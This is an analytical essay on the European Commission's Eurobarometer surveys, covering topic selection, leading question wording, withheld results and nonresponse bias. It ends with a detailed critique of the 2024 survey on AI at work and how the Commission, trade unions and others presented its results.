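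Signorelli (2012), who worked for both the Commission and the European Parliament's polling unit, describes the next stage in *The EU and public opinions*. The DG that ordered the survey, the Eurobarometer unit and the polling firm meet to negotiate the questionnaire. The unit's job is to keep out questions that are biased or too complicated, but DGs seldom want to change what they have asked for, and the unit's officials often defend the firm against its client. Each side's influence depends on how well the DG understands polling and how politically sensitive the topic is. In 2012 the unit belonged to DG Communication's Research and Speechwriting section, so the officials who checked the questions worked alongside speechwriters.

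The firm drafts the questionnaire in English and French, and polling institutes in each country translate it. Interviewers then visit about 1,000 people per member state, or about 500 in Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus. Each round has room for about 150 questions, and an interview takes more than an hour on average. When the two yearly rounds could no longer fit all the Special Eurobarometers, the Commission added more, and in spring 2013 there were four. The firm weights and compiles the answers, and the Eurobarometer unit summarises them and puts the report online. The Commission does not have to run polls, but it must publish the results of any it runs. Most reports come out soon after fieldwork with a press release, though the data files can stay under embargo for up to two years.

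### Topics polled and topics left out

Haverland and colleagues listed the 400 Special Eurobarometers on the Commission's website from 1970 to November 2014. The highest official number was 419, and some numbers in the series were missing. They thought the most likely explanation was untidy administration, but did not rule out that the Commission had hidden some surveys. Two researchers independently sorted the listed surveys by topic, using a codebook of 22 policy areas that political scientists designed to cover everything governments do.

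Before the 1990s the Commission rarely ordered more than five surveys a year. It ordered almost ten a year on average in the 1990s and about 15 in the 2000s. By then it could no longer assume that people quietly approved of European integration. After French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, the Commission described the analysis of Eurobarometer data as one of the most important ways of listening to citizens.

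Haverland and colleagues then compared the topics with the division of powers in the EU's Lisbon Treaty. They could place 299 of the Commission's surveys within that division.

| Who has the power to act | Examples | Special Eurobarometers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU alone | Trade, competition, customs | 9 | 3% |
| The EU and member states together | Environment, consumer protection, justice | 231 | 77% |
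| Member states, with EU coordination | Employment, foreign policy | 33 | 11% |
| Member states alone | Education, culture, health care | 26 | 9% |

The shared powers cover more policy areas than the others, which explains some, but not most, of the difference. There were about 19 surveys per area of shared power and fewer than two per area that belongs to the EU alone. Within the shared powers, the Commission polled most about areas the EU had entered recently. It ordered 39 surveys on freedom, security and justice, nearly all of them in the last ten years of the period.

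No Special Eurobarometer focused on immigration, asylum or border control, and none on the EU budget, taxation or competition policy. The Commission ordered 28 on agriculture, including seven on food safety and seven on biotechnology, but none mainly about farm subsidies. The only Special Eurobarometer that explicitly dealt with moving money from richer to poorer regions dates from 1980.

Three departments, DG Communication, DG Employment and Social Affairs, and DG Health and Consumer Affairs, ordered about half of the 345 surveys. DG Employment later ordered the survey on AI at work. Nine other departments, including Trade, Competition and Budget, ordered 15 in total. Signorelli's table, which ends in 2011 and uses a different counting method, puts DG Research second and DG Communication fourth, with fewer than half as many surveys as DG Employment. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain,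 but Health and Employment are near the top in both counts.

Haverland and colleagues argue that the choice of survey topics matters whatever the reasons for it. If a large majority in most countries wants the EU to deal with a problem, the Commission has a strong argument against reluctant governments. Because it asks the same questions everywhere, it can even claim that European public opinion supports it. Nobody can make such a claim about a topic without a survey, and people who want a different policy have no figures to cite. Public opinion on that topic therefore cannot influence policy, at least through the Special Eurobarometer.

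A survey on agriculture shows how a topic gains weight when the Commission does ask about it. In 2011, shortly before proposing a reform of its farm policy, the Commission announced that a Eurobarometer had found broad support for tying payments to environmental protection and for limiting what any one farm could receive. Dacian Cioloș, the agriculture commissioner, said the poll confirmed that key concepts of "our reform" had wide public support. This is a clear example of legitimating use, because he presented the results as backing for a reform whose main ideas he had already adopted.

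The argument about silence needs some qualification. The Standard Eurobarometer has often included questions about attitudes to immigrants, and in 2018 the Commission published a Special Eurobarometer on their integration. Until then, the Eurobarometer lacked a detailed survey of what people wanted done.

It is harder to say why the Commission left these gaps. If it polled to listen to the public, it should have asked most about the areas where it had the most power, but it asked least about those. If it polled to gain new powers, its interest in recently acquired areas makes sense, but it should also have asked more about areas that still belonged to member states. Haverland and colleagues raise the possibility that it avoided subjects likely to produce unwelcome answers. That would fit the gaps on subsidies, because redistribution creates visible losers, and on asylum, because immigration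 is sensitive. A simpler explanation for the gaps on customs and competition policy is that most people have no opinion about them.

### Wording that favours integration

A department can also steer a survey after it has chosen the topic. *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda* (Höpner and Jurczyk 2015), a revised English version of a 2012 German article, makes the most detailed case that the Commission did so. Höpner and Jurczyk reviewed the 93 Standard Eurobarometer questionnaires from 1995 to 2010. According to Haverland and colleagues, they used the German versions. They judged the questionnaires by ten rules from survey textbooks. Under these rules, questions should be simple, avoid complicated hypothetical situations, require only knowledge that people have, raise one issue at a time, use clear terms and give exact time references. Lists of statements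 should include negative as well as positive ones. Questions should not lead, answer options should be balanced and complete, and earlier questions should not influence later answers.

Höpner and Jurczyk found that the Eurobarometer clearly broke seven rules. Apart from some doubtful cases, they found that its questions did not ask about two issues at once, use unclear terms or refer vaguely to time.

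One example is a list of statements about the EU that people were asked to agree or disagree with. Nearly all were favourable, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements would have raised the EU's scores. In spring 2008 the Commission added a negative one, "The European Union imposes its views on (OUR COUNTRY)". Sixty per cent agreed, more than for any other statement on the list, and the Commission dropped it after two surveys. It also dropped two favourable statements that had drawn little agreement. Only 25 per cent had agreed that the Commission listened to their voice on European issues, and 22 per cent that members of the European Parliament did. The tendency to agree may have inflated the 60 per cent too, but that would be a reason to add an opposite statement and keep both.

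Answer options can have the same effect. A 1995 question asked how soon countries such as Poland and Hungary should join the EU and offered three time spans. Respondents could oppose their joining only by saying so unprompted, which half of them did, according to Höpner and Jurczyk. Another long-running question asked whether the respondent's country had benefited from membership and offered no neutral answer. In Germany in 2006, 49 per cent said it had and 41 per cent said it had not. In the same year the German polling group Forschungsgruppe Wahlen asked whether membership brought the German population mainly advantages, mainly disadvantages or both. 46 per cent said both, 29 per cent mainly disadvantages and 22 per cent mainly advantages. The two questions differ in other ways, but many of the Eurobarometer's 49 per cent probably had mixed feelings.

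Höpner and Jurczyk's neatest evidence comes from two surveys in 2003 that asked which EU actions should be a priority. In the first, 33 per cent chose "successful enlargement" of the Union. In the second, 27 per cent chose an item about "welcoming new member countries". General support for enlargement rose only from 46 to 47 per cent between the two. Höpner and Jurczyk attribute the six-point drop to the loss of the word "successful". But the Commission rewrote the whole phrase, and "welcoming" isn't neutral either, so the comparison does not measure the effect of that single word.

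The Commission sometimes claimed more than the survey questions supported. In 2007 a Flash Eurobarometer asked whether Europe should have its own satellite navigation system and whether the EU should pay to finish Galileo, the system it was building. The question gave the extra cost as 2.4 billion euros and compared it to about 400 kilometres of motorway. About 80 per cent wanted an independent system, and the Commission announced that an "overwhelming majority" was in favour, although 60 per cent of respondents had never heard of Galileo.

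### The replies

In 2012, Andrej Hunko, a left-wing member of the Bundestag, asked whether the government shared the suspicion of strategic manipulation raised in the German article. The government answered that it did not and saw no reason to take the matter up with the Commission.

In 2013 Bläser, an official in the Research and Speechwriting unit, gave a fuller reply in *Europa im Spiegel der öffentlichen Meinung*. He points out that the Commission hires an independent institute, chosen by public tender, to design the questionnaires, conduct the interviews and interpret the data. But he also says that the Commission agrees the questions with the institute, and according to Signorelli the department that orders a survey rarely gives way. The institute's independence therefore protects the interviewing better than the wording of the questions, which Höpner and Jurczyk had criticised.

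Bläser adds that the Commission behaves like any other client, including the German government, and that neither its methods nor its results are secret. Both points are fair, and critics could make their case only because the questionnaires were open to inspection. But publishing a questionnaire does not stop its questions from being leading.

Bläser's best argument is that ten examples cannot establish systematic manipulation. He counts more than 200 different questions on European integration between 2005 and 2012, many of them negatively worded. (He gives those years as the period under review, although it was 1995 to 2010.) Höpner and Jurczyk do not report what share of all the questions was faulty, so a reader can't tell whether their examples are typical or the worst ones. Bläser doesn't say how many of the questions he counted were negatively worded, either.

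Höpner and Jurczyk answer that every fault they found favoured integration, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If each of ten faults were equally likely to lean either way, the probability that all ten lean towards integration would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent, but the Eurobarometer copies many questions from one survey to the next, and one official's habits could produce several faults. It also assumes that Höpner and Jurczyk, as critics of the Commission, would notice a question slanted against the EU as readily as one slanted towards it. They concede that officials who believe in integration might have written favourable questions without meaning to mislead, although they think this highly unlikely.

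The Commission also repaired some of the faults. From 1997 to 2001 it asked what the EU meant to people and offered six favourable descriptions and two critical ones, with the critical ones near the bottom of the list. It corrected the imbalance in 2002, and from 2006 interviewers varied the order. It also dropped "successful" from the enlargement item. Someone set on manipulating the results would have had little reason to make these changes. But an item about "successfully implementing" the euro, two lines below the one on enlargement, stayed in 21 more surveys.

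Several prominent Eurobarometer questions made pro-EU answers easier to give, and the Commission sometimes quoted the results without mentioning this. That supports a narrower charge than propaganda. The evidence that the bias was intentional is weaker. It is strongest where the Commission removed statements soon after they produced bad results, but there are few such examples, and limited space in the questionnaire may explain them.

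### Results the Commission did not want

A biased question can still show whether opinion is rising or falling if its wording stays the same. The Eurobarometer's long series of repeated questions are therefore its most valuable product, and dropping one does more damage than adding a poorly worded new question.

Since 1973 interviewers had asked whether membership was a good thing, a bad thing or neither for the respondent's country. Signorelli reports that the share answering "a good thing" fell from 53 per cent in November 2009 to 49 per cent in spring 2010 and 47 per cent in May 2011. The Commission put the May 2011 figure in its online search tool but left it out of the Standard report. Signorelli says that the Commission dropped the question in June 2010, which conflicts with his own figure for that spring, so the date of the first omission is unclear. He considers the political motive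 obvious but cites no document or witness for it, and the European Parliament went on asking the question in its own Eurobarometers. The foreword to his study mentions declining trust in the EU's institutions, so the Commission had not suppressed all the bad news.

The other case is better documented. In 2003 a Flash Eurobarometer on Iraq and world peace asked 7,515 people in the 15 member states whether each country on a list threatened peace. Israel came first, with 59 per cent calling it a threat, ahead of the United States, North Korea and Iran with 53 per cent each. The Commission published only part of the results and left out this question. After the Spanish newspaper *El País* revealed the omitted question, the Commission denied any political motive and blamed technical problems with the analysis. Its leaders took three days to accept that they had to publish.

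The affair shows that officials could put an awkward question in a survey, and that their superiors tried to hold back the answer. Signorelli concludes that the Commission's political leaders put slight pressure on the Eurobarometer without controlling it. According to him, the Eurobarometer's officials had to swear secrecy, and people in DG Communication still spoke years later of a "before" and an "after". The easiest way to avoid a repeat was to leave such questions out, since there would then be no unpublished result for a newspaper to find. People who had worked on Saskatchewan's polls suspected their government of doing this.

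### People who do not answer

Well-worded questions can still give a misleading result if the people who answer them are unrepresentative. The Eurobarometer selects households at random, which is better than relying on volunteers, but many people refuse to take part. In 2019 Christian Bennike of the Danish newspaper *Information* reported that response rates between 2016 and 2018 were around 14 to 15 per cent in the countries where they were lowest. He argued that people hostile to the EU were less willing to take part and that the surveys therefore overstated support for it.

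A low response rate does not distort a result by itself. The error is

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

where *r* is the response rate, *R* is the share of respondents who hold a view and *N* is the share among people who did not respond. Suppose that 15 per cent respond, that 55 per cent of them trust the EU and that only 45 per cent of the others do. The survey then overstates trust by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 points, whereas the ordinary margin of error for 1,000 people is about 3. If the two groups have the same opinions, the bias is zero even at 15 per cent. The difficulty is that nobody has interviewed the people who refused.

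The Commission defended its methods on 5 December 2019, as Zalan reported in *EU Commission defends Eurobarometer methodology*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that conducts its own polls on the EU, summarised the arguments. Commission spokeswoman Dana Spinant said there was no evidence that participants were more positive about the EU than people who declined, and that interviewers do not reveal at the start that they work for an EU institution. That should stop people from refusing because they dislike the EU, but people who distrust institutions in general could still refuse, and they may well distrust the EU too.

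Researchers were divided. Hermann Schmitt, a political scientist at Mannheim, said that nobody could estimate Euroscepticism from a response rate of 15 per cent. Erik Gahner Larsen, a data analyst, compared samples and found no sign that those with lower response rates were more supportive of the EU. This was the right kind of test, though other differences between the samples could hide a modest bias. The Bertelsmann Stiftung found that its own surveys showed trends very similar to the Eurobarometer's. This is better evidence that the Eurobarometer tracks changes in opinion than that it gets the level right, because a survey that always overstates support by eight points will show the same trend as an accurate one.

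The dispute revived in August 2025, when the Dutch pollster Maurice de Hond claimed that the Dutch, Swedish and Finnish samples contained too many highly educated people and too many people with progressive left-wing views, both groups that tend to favour the EU. Van Houwelingen, a member of the Dutch parliament for the Eurosceptic party Forum for Democracy, raised the matter in an exchange with the foreign minister, Van Weel (*Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, Van Houwelingen and Van Weel, 2025). Van Houwelingen said that the survey's client and Verian, the firm that conducts its interviews in the Netherlands, knew of the problem and had refused to change the survey because "continuity" mattered more to them.

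The minister did not say whether this was true. He replied that the European Parliament had ordered the survey, which included an explanation of its method and sampling, and that it was not for the government to judge how others conduct opinion research. An internal ministry note, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen FVD aan M over de Eurobarometer* (2025), had recommended this reply. In May 2026 Van Houwelingen proposed a motion criticising official reports that rely on the Eurobarometer (Van Houwelingen, *Motie van het lid Van Houwelingen*, 2026).

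The complaint about education is easier to check than the one about refusals, because national statistics show how many people have a degree. Weighting by education would correct that imbalance, but not a tendency for people who like the EU to be more willing to answer. A new weighting would shift the figures in a single survey, which would look like a change of opinion. But the firm could publish results with the old and new weights side by side for a few surveys, which would preserve the trend and show the size of the error. Without weighting by education, a Eurobarometer percentage from one of these countries is a less reliable guide to support than its margin of error suggests, on any subject where graduates differ from other people.

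### Do the Commission's priorities follow public concern?

None of this shows that the Commission ignores the public, and research by Koop, Reh and Bressanelli, summarised in *The European Commission is no longer technocratic*, suggests that it does not. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, and its annual work programme lists its plans, marks some as priorities and withdraws others. The researchers studied almost 2,000 laws from 1999 to 2019, under four Commission presidents, and compared the priorities with the salience of each issue.

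Laws on issues that people cared about were more likely to become priorities. Juncker set more priorities than his predecessors, but the pattern goes back at least to the early 2000s. Hostility to the EU did not reduce the number of priorities, although it made the Commission more likely to withdraw proposals. Koop and colleagues call the effect of public concern "strong and robust" but give no figure for its size, as they are writing for general readers.

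This evidence covers two decades and a wide range of laws, which makes it better than any single survey. Events can still explain some of the link between public concern and the Commission's priorities. Public concern about migration and the number of priorities on migration both rose sharply under Juncker, but the arrival of large numbers of refugees in 2015 would have pushed up both even if no official had read a poll. Salience also shows only which problems people want dealt with, not what they want done about them. Some people who name migration as a major problem may want more border guards, while others may want a fairer distribution of refugees among countries. A Commission that makes migration a priority responds to both groups without choosing between them.

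Koop and colleagues treat responsiveness as partly self-interested. They point out that EU institutions can use public dissatisfaction to seek new powers, and that the Commission sets priorities partly to signal that it is listening. The same priority can therefore respond to public concern and help gain support for a wider role.

In his first term, which began in 2004, Commission President José Manuel Barroso had notes on the main findings from Eurobarometers and national polls sent to all the Commissioners, similar to the digest Angela Merkel received on Fridays. The notes stopped in his second term, and Signorelli could not find out why.

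The link between polls and legislation looks weaker at the level of departments. *Agenda-setting by the European Commission* (Haverland, de Ruiter and Van de Walle 2018), a later version of the same study, checks whether the DGs that planned the most legislation also ordered the most Special Eurobarometers. The relationship was weak, and it should have been much stronger if departments ordered surveys mainly to prepare laws.

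## Artificial intelligence at work: the Eurobarometer survey of 2024 and its press release of 2025

In spring 2024 the European Commission's employment department, DG Employment, Social Affairs and Inclusion, ordered Special Eurobarometer 554, a survey on AI at work. Verian, the Commission's polling contractor, interviewed 26,415 people aged 15 and over in the 27 member states between 25 April and 22 May. The Commission published the results on 13 February 2025 under the headline that most Europeans support the use of AI in the workplace. On the same day Europe's trade unions announced that the same results showed huge support for a new law to regulate AI at work.

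### What was still undecided when fieldwork began

The full report, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), includes the questionnaire and notes the source of each question. Four of the eleven questions had predecessors in the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017), a March 2017 survey issued by the department for digital policy. DG Employment added the other seven, nearly all of which concerned employers. They covered whether software had hired people, set their shifts, watched them or judged their work, whether anyone had told them about it, and which rules would matter.

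The survey came too late to inform two EU laws that bear on AI at work. The European Parliament approved the Platform Work Directive, which limits what delivery and ride-hailing apps may leave to algorithms, on 24 April, the day before interviewing began. National ministers gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May, the day before interviewing ended. But the Commission had not yet decided whether to put similar limits on ordinary employers who use software to schedule, monitor or assess their staff (algorithmic management), and the survey's new questions are well suited to informing that decision.

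Verian interviewed people in the Eurobarometer's usual way, with some interviews by video in five countries. It weighted the answers by gender, age, region and type of area, but not by education, an omission that critics of the Dutch, Swedish and Finnish samples complained about in 2025. Education matters here because 71 per cent of people who had studied until at least the age of 20 took a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 42 per cent of those who had left school by 15. If a sample had five points too many of the most educated and five points too few of the early leavers, the positive share would be 0.05 × 29, or about 1.5 points, too high, which would not overturn any of the survey's majorities.

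### A definition with a benefit built in

Interviewers first read out an introduction that defined digital technologies as ones that "use data and computing to help people do their work more efficiently", and gave laptops, smartphones and video calls as examples. Respondents therefore heard that the technology helps workers before they answered any questions. Someone whose employer uses software to count her keystrokes would have had to disregard the definition to say that the software does not help her. The part on AI was more balanced, mentioning better medical diagnoses and driverless cars but also systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

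The breadth of the definition is a bigger problem than its favourable tone. The opening question was about the effect of "the most recent digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence". Among people in work, 66 per cent saw a positive effect on their own job. That figure would include a nurse who has never used AI but likes the app she uses to swap shifts, and nobody can separate her answer from that of someone who uses a chatbot all day. Two weeks after publication, Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary by the firm's own analyst, reported that 62 per cent believe AI benefits the economy, although that figure came from the same question about digital technologies in general.

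American pollsters have run into a similar difficulty. When Ipsos asked in 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, Americans split almost evenly, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited by it. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an article in the newsletter secondraven, repeated one of the two polls with 500 adults, used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of, and concluded that they had different things in mind when they judged "AI". The two polls also asked different questions, and a person can see more benefits than drawbacks and still be worried, so the different meanings of "AI" probably explain only part of the gap.

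The headline figure of 62 per cent positive for AI in the workplace came from a question about "robots and Artificial Intelligence". The explanation after the question gave two examples, a robot that operates alongside a surgeon and an automatic supermarket till. Neither resembles software that ranks job applicants or sets a warehouse worker's targets.

### Nine statements to agree or disagree with

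Respondents also heard nine statements about robots and AI, in varying order. Four were favourable, three were unfavourable, and two, on the pace of work and on careful management, could be read either way. The list is more balanced than those Höpner and Jurczyk criticised, but some of its statements are flawed.

One statement in the survey called robots and AI "a good thing for society, because they help people" at work and at home. This combines a judgement with a reason, so someone who thinks that robots help individuals but harm society has no accurate answer, and neither does someone who approves of AI because it might cure diseases. Including the reason also reminds respondents of a benefit as they decide. The statement that robots and AI "steal" people's jobs is equally loaded. Of the respondents, 63 per cent agreed with the first statement and 66 per cent with the second, so at least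 29 per cent agreed with both. They may have meant it, since a machine can help one worker and replace another, but a tendency to agree would produce the same result.

Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, studied the Eurobarometers of 2012, 2014 and 2017, which contained an earlier version of the statement, praising robots for helping people. Agreement was 76 per cent in 2012 and 72 per cent in 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. It fell to 68 per cent in 2017 and 63 per cent in 2024.

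The latest step in this apparently steady loss of enthusiasm is doubtful. Four of the nine statements had also been used in 2017, and agreement with all of them fell, by five points on AI's benefit to society, four on the need for careful management, six on AI stealing jobs and eight on more jobs disappearing than appearing. It would be odd if Europeans had become both less impressed by AI and less worried about it. They may have become more willing to disagree with an interviewer, or the survey procedure may have changed. In 2017 the questions came after others on tobacco and climate change, according to the archive record of that Eurobarometer round. In 2024 they shared a round with questions on the rule of law and on energy policy, as the dataset's title shows, and probably followed the ones on the rule of law.

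The evidence is better for the earlier decline in Europeans' attitudes towards robots, which came well before ChatGPT. Gnambs and Appel combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9 for 80,396 respondents, and the average fell from 6.2 in 2012 to 5.8 in 2017, or 0.21 standard deviations. Comfort with a robot assisting at work fell from 5.1 to 4.2 on a similar scale, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations, which they consider moderate.

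In 2024, 84 per cent of respondents agreed that robots and AI "require careful management", the highest share for any of the nine statements. The share was 91 per cent in 2012 and 89 per cent in 2014. Few people would oppose careful management of anything, so the answers provide little information. The statement also does not specify who should manage robots and AI, so a supporter of strict EU law and an employer who thinks firms should be left to handle AI sensibly can both agree with it.

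### Eight uses and five rules

The most informative question named eight things that employers might do with digital technologies, including AI, and asked how people perceived each.

| Use in the workplace | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocating tasks, managing schedules and shifts | 49% | 44% |
| Collecting and storing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% |
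| Gathering extra information on job applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selecting applicants | 36% | 57% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% |

More respondents were negative than positive about six of the eight uses. The answers range over 51 points, which shows that respondents distinguished between the uses rather than judging technology in general. An official deciding which practices to restrict would learn more from this table than from the 62 per cent figure.

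Interviewers also asked whether technology had ever performed six such activities in the respondent's workplace. The options for yes were "all the time" and "often", and those for no were "rarely" and "never". Twenty-four per cent of respondents reported monitoring, 22 per cent the allocation of tasks and 18 per cent hiring. The survey appears to have counted people who had rarely encountered these practices as never having encountered them, so the true shares are probably higher.

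The question about rules was even weaker. Respondents rated how important five rules would be in "addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of digital technologies at work. Protecting workers' privacy ranked highest at 82 per cent, followed by involving workers and their representatives in the design and adoption of technology (77), more transparency in personnel decisions (75), prohibiting fully automated decision-making (74) and limiting automated monitoring (72). These percentages combine "very important" and "somewhat important" answers. Only 40 per cent rated the ban on fully automated decisions "very important".

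All five results fall within ten points of one another, and the wording of the question probably made very different results unlikely. It assumed that the rules would reduce risks and increase benefits, and it mentioned no costs, such as slower hiring or extra paperwork for a small firm. Respondents who thought a rule would do harm could only call it unimportant. Interviewers also did not explain that EU data protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, so some of the 74 per cent may have been asking for a rule that largely exists.

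The Commission had already asked in a Eurobarometer whether people would support a rule if it raised prices. In December 2019 interviewers asked whether manufacturers should have to make digital devices easier to repair. Almost eight in ten said yes, but only four in ten did if prices would rise, according to a library summary of Eurobarometer's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitalisation on daily lives* (2020). EP Think Tank's *Should manufacturers be required to make it easier to repair digital devices?* (2022), from the European Parliament's research service, reports a steeper drop, with two-thirds of supporters wanting the rule only if consumers did not pay for it. In both accounts, at least half of the support depended on the price. The European Commission's press release for the survey, *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), reported that almost eight in ten were in favour but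 left out the effect of higher prices.

### What experiments on wording have found

Experiments give some idea of how much such choices matter, though none of them tested the Commission's own questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare, then compared pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or technology firms, and worked nationally or internationally. This conjoint experiment combined these features at random, so researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices.

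Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other features. People therefore chose a proposal roughly 56 per cent of the time when it aimed at safety and 44 per cent of the time when it aimed at innovation. If chance set the aim of each proposal separately, both proposals had the same aim in half of the pairs, and those pairs reveal nothing about the preference. Writing *p* for the share of people who chose safety when the aims differed,

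0.56 = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.62. A clear majority thus still wants safety when it means giving up some emphasis on innovation. It is a smaller majority than the Eurobarometer recorded for any of its five rules, although the countries and questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

Respondents in the same experiment also rated each proposal separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign of broad support for regulation. The ratings also show how easily people approve of a proposal when they do not have to give anything up, and Eurobarometer respondents did not have to give anything up when they rated importance. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government regulation and self-regulation by technology firms. The Eurobarometer could not have detected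 this because it did not specify who would make the rules.

A stated cost does not always reduce support as much as it did for repairable devices. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered American voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. The poll had no comparison group that was not told of a cost, so we can't tell how many supporters the warning put off. People may also mind higher shop prices more than a distant loss of national advantage.

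The Commission's favourable introduction could have pushed the figures in the other direction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Participants who read that AI is good for the environment became less supportive of regulating it and more supportive of subsidies for adopting it. If the introduction's sentence about efficiency worked the same way, it would have raised the share who see AI at work positively and lowered the importance people gave to rules. Leaving out the costs of rules would have raised that importance, so the two faults may partly cancel out.

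Style seems to matter much less than content. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version in which the systems "think" and "make decisions", and others read one without such human terms. A further 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. All answered questions before and after reading. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis fits the data than another. For 12 of 13 outcomes across both technologies, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that human terms made no difference. Among those who read about catastrophe, the hypothesis that opinions of AI's effect on society had changed fitted about 147,000 times better than the hypothesis of no change.

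A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is, not how far opinion moved, and these readers spent far longer on the text than a Eurobarometer respondent spends on an introduction. Still, the experiment suggests that calling a system "intelligent" probably biases answers less than mentioning efficiency, surveillance or job losses just before asking for an opinion.

### The press release beside the data

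Most claims in the European Commission's short press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) differ from what survey respondents answered.

| Claim in the press release | What respondents answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Most Europeans support the use of AI in the workplace | 62% took a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace (11% very positive); 32% took a negative one | The questionnaire had no item on whether employers should use more AI or less |
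| Digital technologies, including AI, have a positive impact on jobs, the economy, society and quality of life | 66%, 62%, 56% and 62% | Accurate, but without the falls since 2017: economy 13 points, society 8, quality of life 5 |
| Over 70% believe that robots and AI improve productivity | 73% agreed that they increase the pace at which workers complete tasks | Faster work can also mean more pressure |
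| A majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work | 53% agreed that they "can be used to make accurate decisions"; 38% disagreed | People judged what AI can do, not what it should do |
| 84% think AI requires careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace | 84% agreed that robots and AI require careful management | The press release added the purpose and the place |

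The claim about decisions is the most misleading, because someone can believe that a machine is accurate and still want a person to decide. In the survey, 53 per cent thought AI could make accurate decisions and 74 per cent thought it important to prohibit fully automated ones, so at least 27 per cent must have held both views. That is at least half of the people whom the Commission described as supporting AI decisions.

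The report was more careful about productivity than the press release. Its conclusion warned that readers should weigh the faster pace against "possible work intensification", with risks for individuals and society. The Commission could fairly have written that people think AI speeds up work, which many workers might not welcome.

The press release also left out the findings that 78 per cent view automatic firing negatively and that 66 per cent expect AI and robots to destroy more jobs than they create. More surprisingly, it gave none of the ratings of the five rules. If the Commission had wanted the survey mainly to justify new powers for itself, it would have had good reason to publish these figures.

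One defence for leaving the falls since 2017 out of the press release is that the question had a new introduction and different wording in 2024. If the new version made people think of ChatGPT rather than smartphones, part of the 13-point fall reflects a change of subject. But the Commission considered the comparison reliable enough to publish elsewhere. Eurobarometer's official infographic, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), prints all three falls, marked with an asterisk, and the report lists them among its key findings. The press release, which journalists were most likely to read, omitted these unwelcome results. The infographic also makes opinion look more favourable than the survey showed, by stating that most Europeans "support" rules that they had only rated as important.

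### Nearly nine months to publication

The release came two days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where representatives of 80 countries met on 10 and 11 February. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke there of embracing "a way of life where AI is everywhere". A headline about European support for AI at work suited that message. The timing alone does not prove intent, because EU politics has so many AI events that almost any release date would have fallen near one.

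The Commission published the 2017 survey within about two months of fieldwork and the 2019 one within three, but this time it took nearly nine. The report seems to have been ready long before its release. Its introduction describes the Platform Work Directive as still awaiting final adoption, and ministers adopted it in October 2024, so the passage dates from at least four months before the release. One harmless explanation is that officials held the survey until a new commissioner could present it, since European elections took place in June 2024 and a new Commission took office on 1 December. The delay still let the new Commission choose the political setting in which the figures appeared.

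The European Commission's press release linked the results to the Competitiveness Compass, its economic strategy of 29 January 2025. It said they "align with" the strategy's aim of bringing AI into workplaces to boost innovation and productivity. This is a mild form of legitimating use, because the Commission presented the survey as consistent with a strategy it had adopted two weeks earlier. But interviewers had not asked whether the EU should promote AI at work, or about the billions of euros in training funds that the press release went on to list.

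### Who used the results, and for what

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) responded on the day of publication with its own release, *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*. It listed the ratings of all five rules, which the Commission's press release had omitted. ETUC could list them only because the full tables were public. Its general secretary, Esther Lynch, called on the Commission to "act on its own research" and propose a directive on AI at work as part of its planned package on quality jobs.

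ETUC also overstated the findings. Respondents rated rules but were not asked whether the EU, a national parliament, a collective agreement or an employer should make them. ETUC added that people were more positive about AI in countries with strong collective bargaining. That fits Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where 79 per cent or more were positive, but not France, where collective agreements cover almost every employee and 53 per cent were positive. The Nordic countries also have the most confident users of digital technology, which could explain their positive views instead.

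The two official readings then spread separately. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ took the unions' side in *EU poll shows strong support for AI protections at work*, which opens, like ETUC's statement, with public support for EU action. It also described the Irish respondents as workers, although interviewers had put the question to everyone, including pensioners and students. CEPIS, a European association of IT professionals, followed the Commission. Its *New Eurobarometer Report* says that the 84 per cent want careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, a finding that appears only in the press release. In *77% of EU Workers Want Managers Involved in AI Design and Execution*, the managers' union CEC European Managers changed the results to suit its members. The 77 per cent had said it was important to involve "workers and their representatives". Verian, which had no policy to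 defend, subtitled its commentary "European opinion divided".

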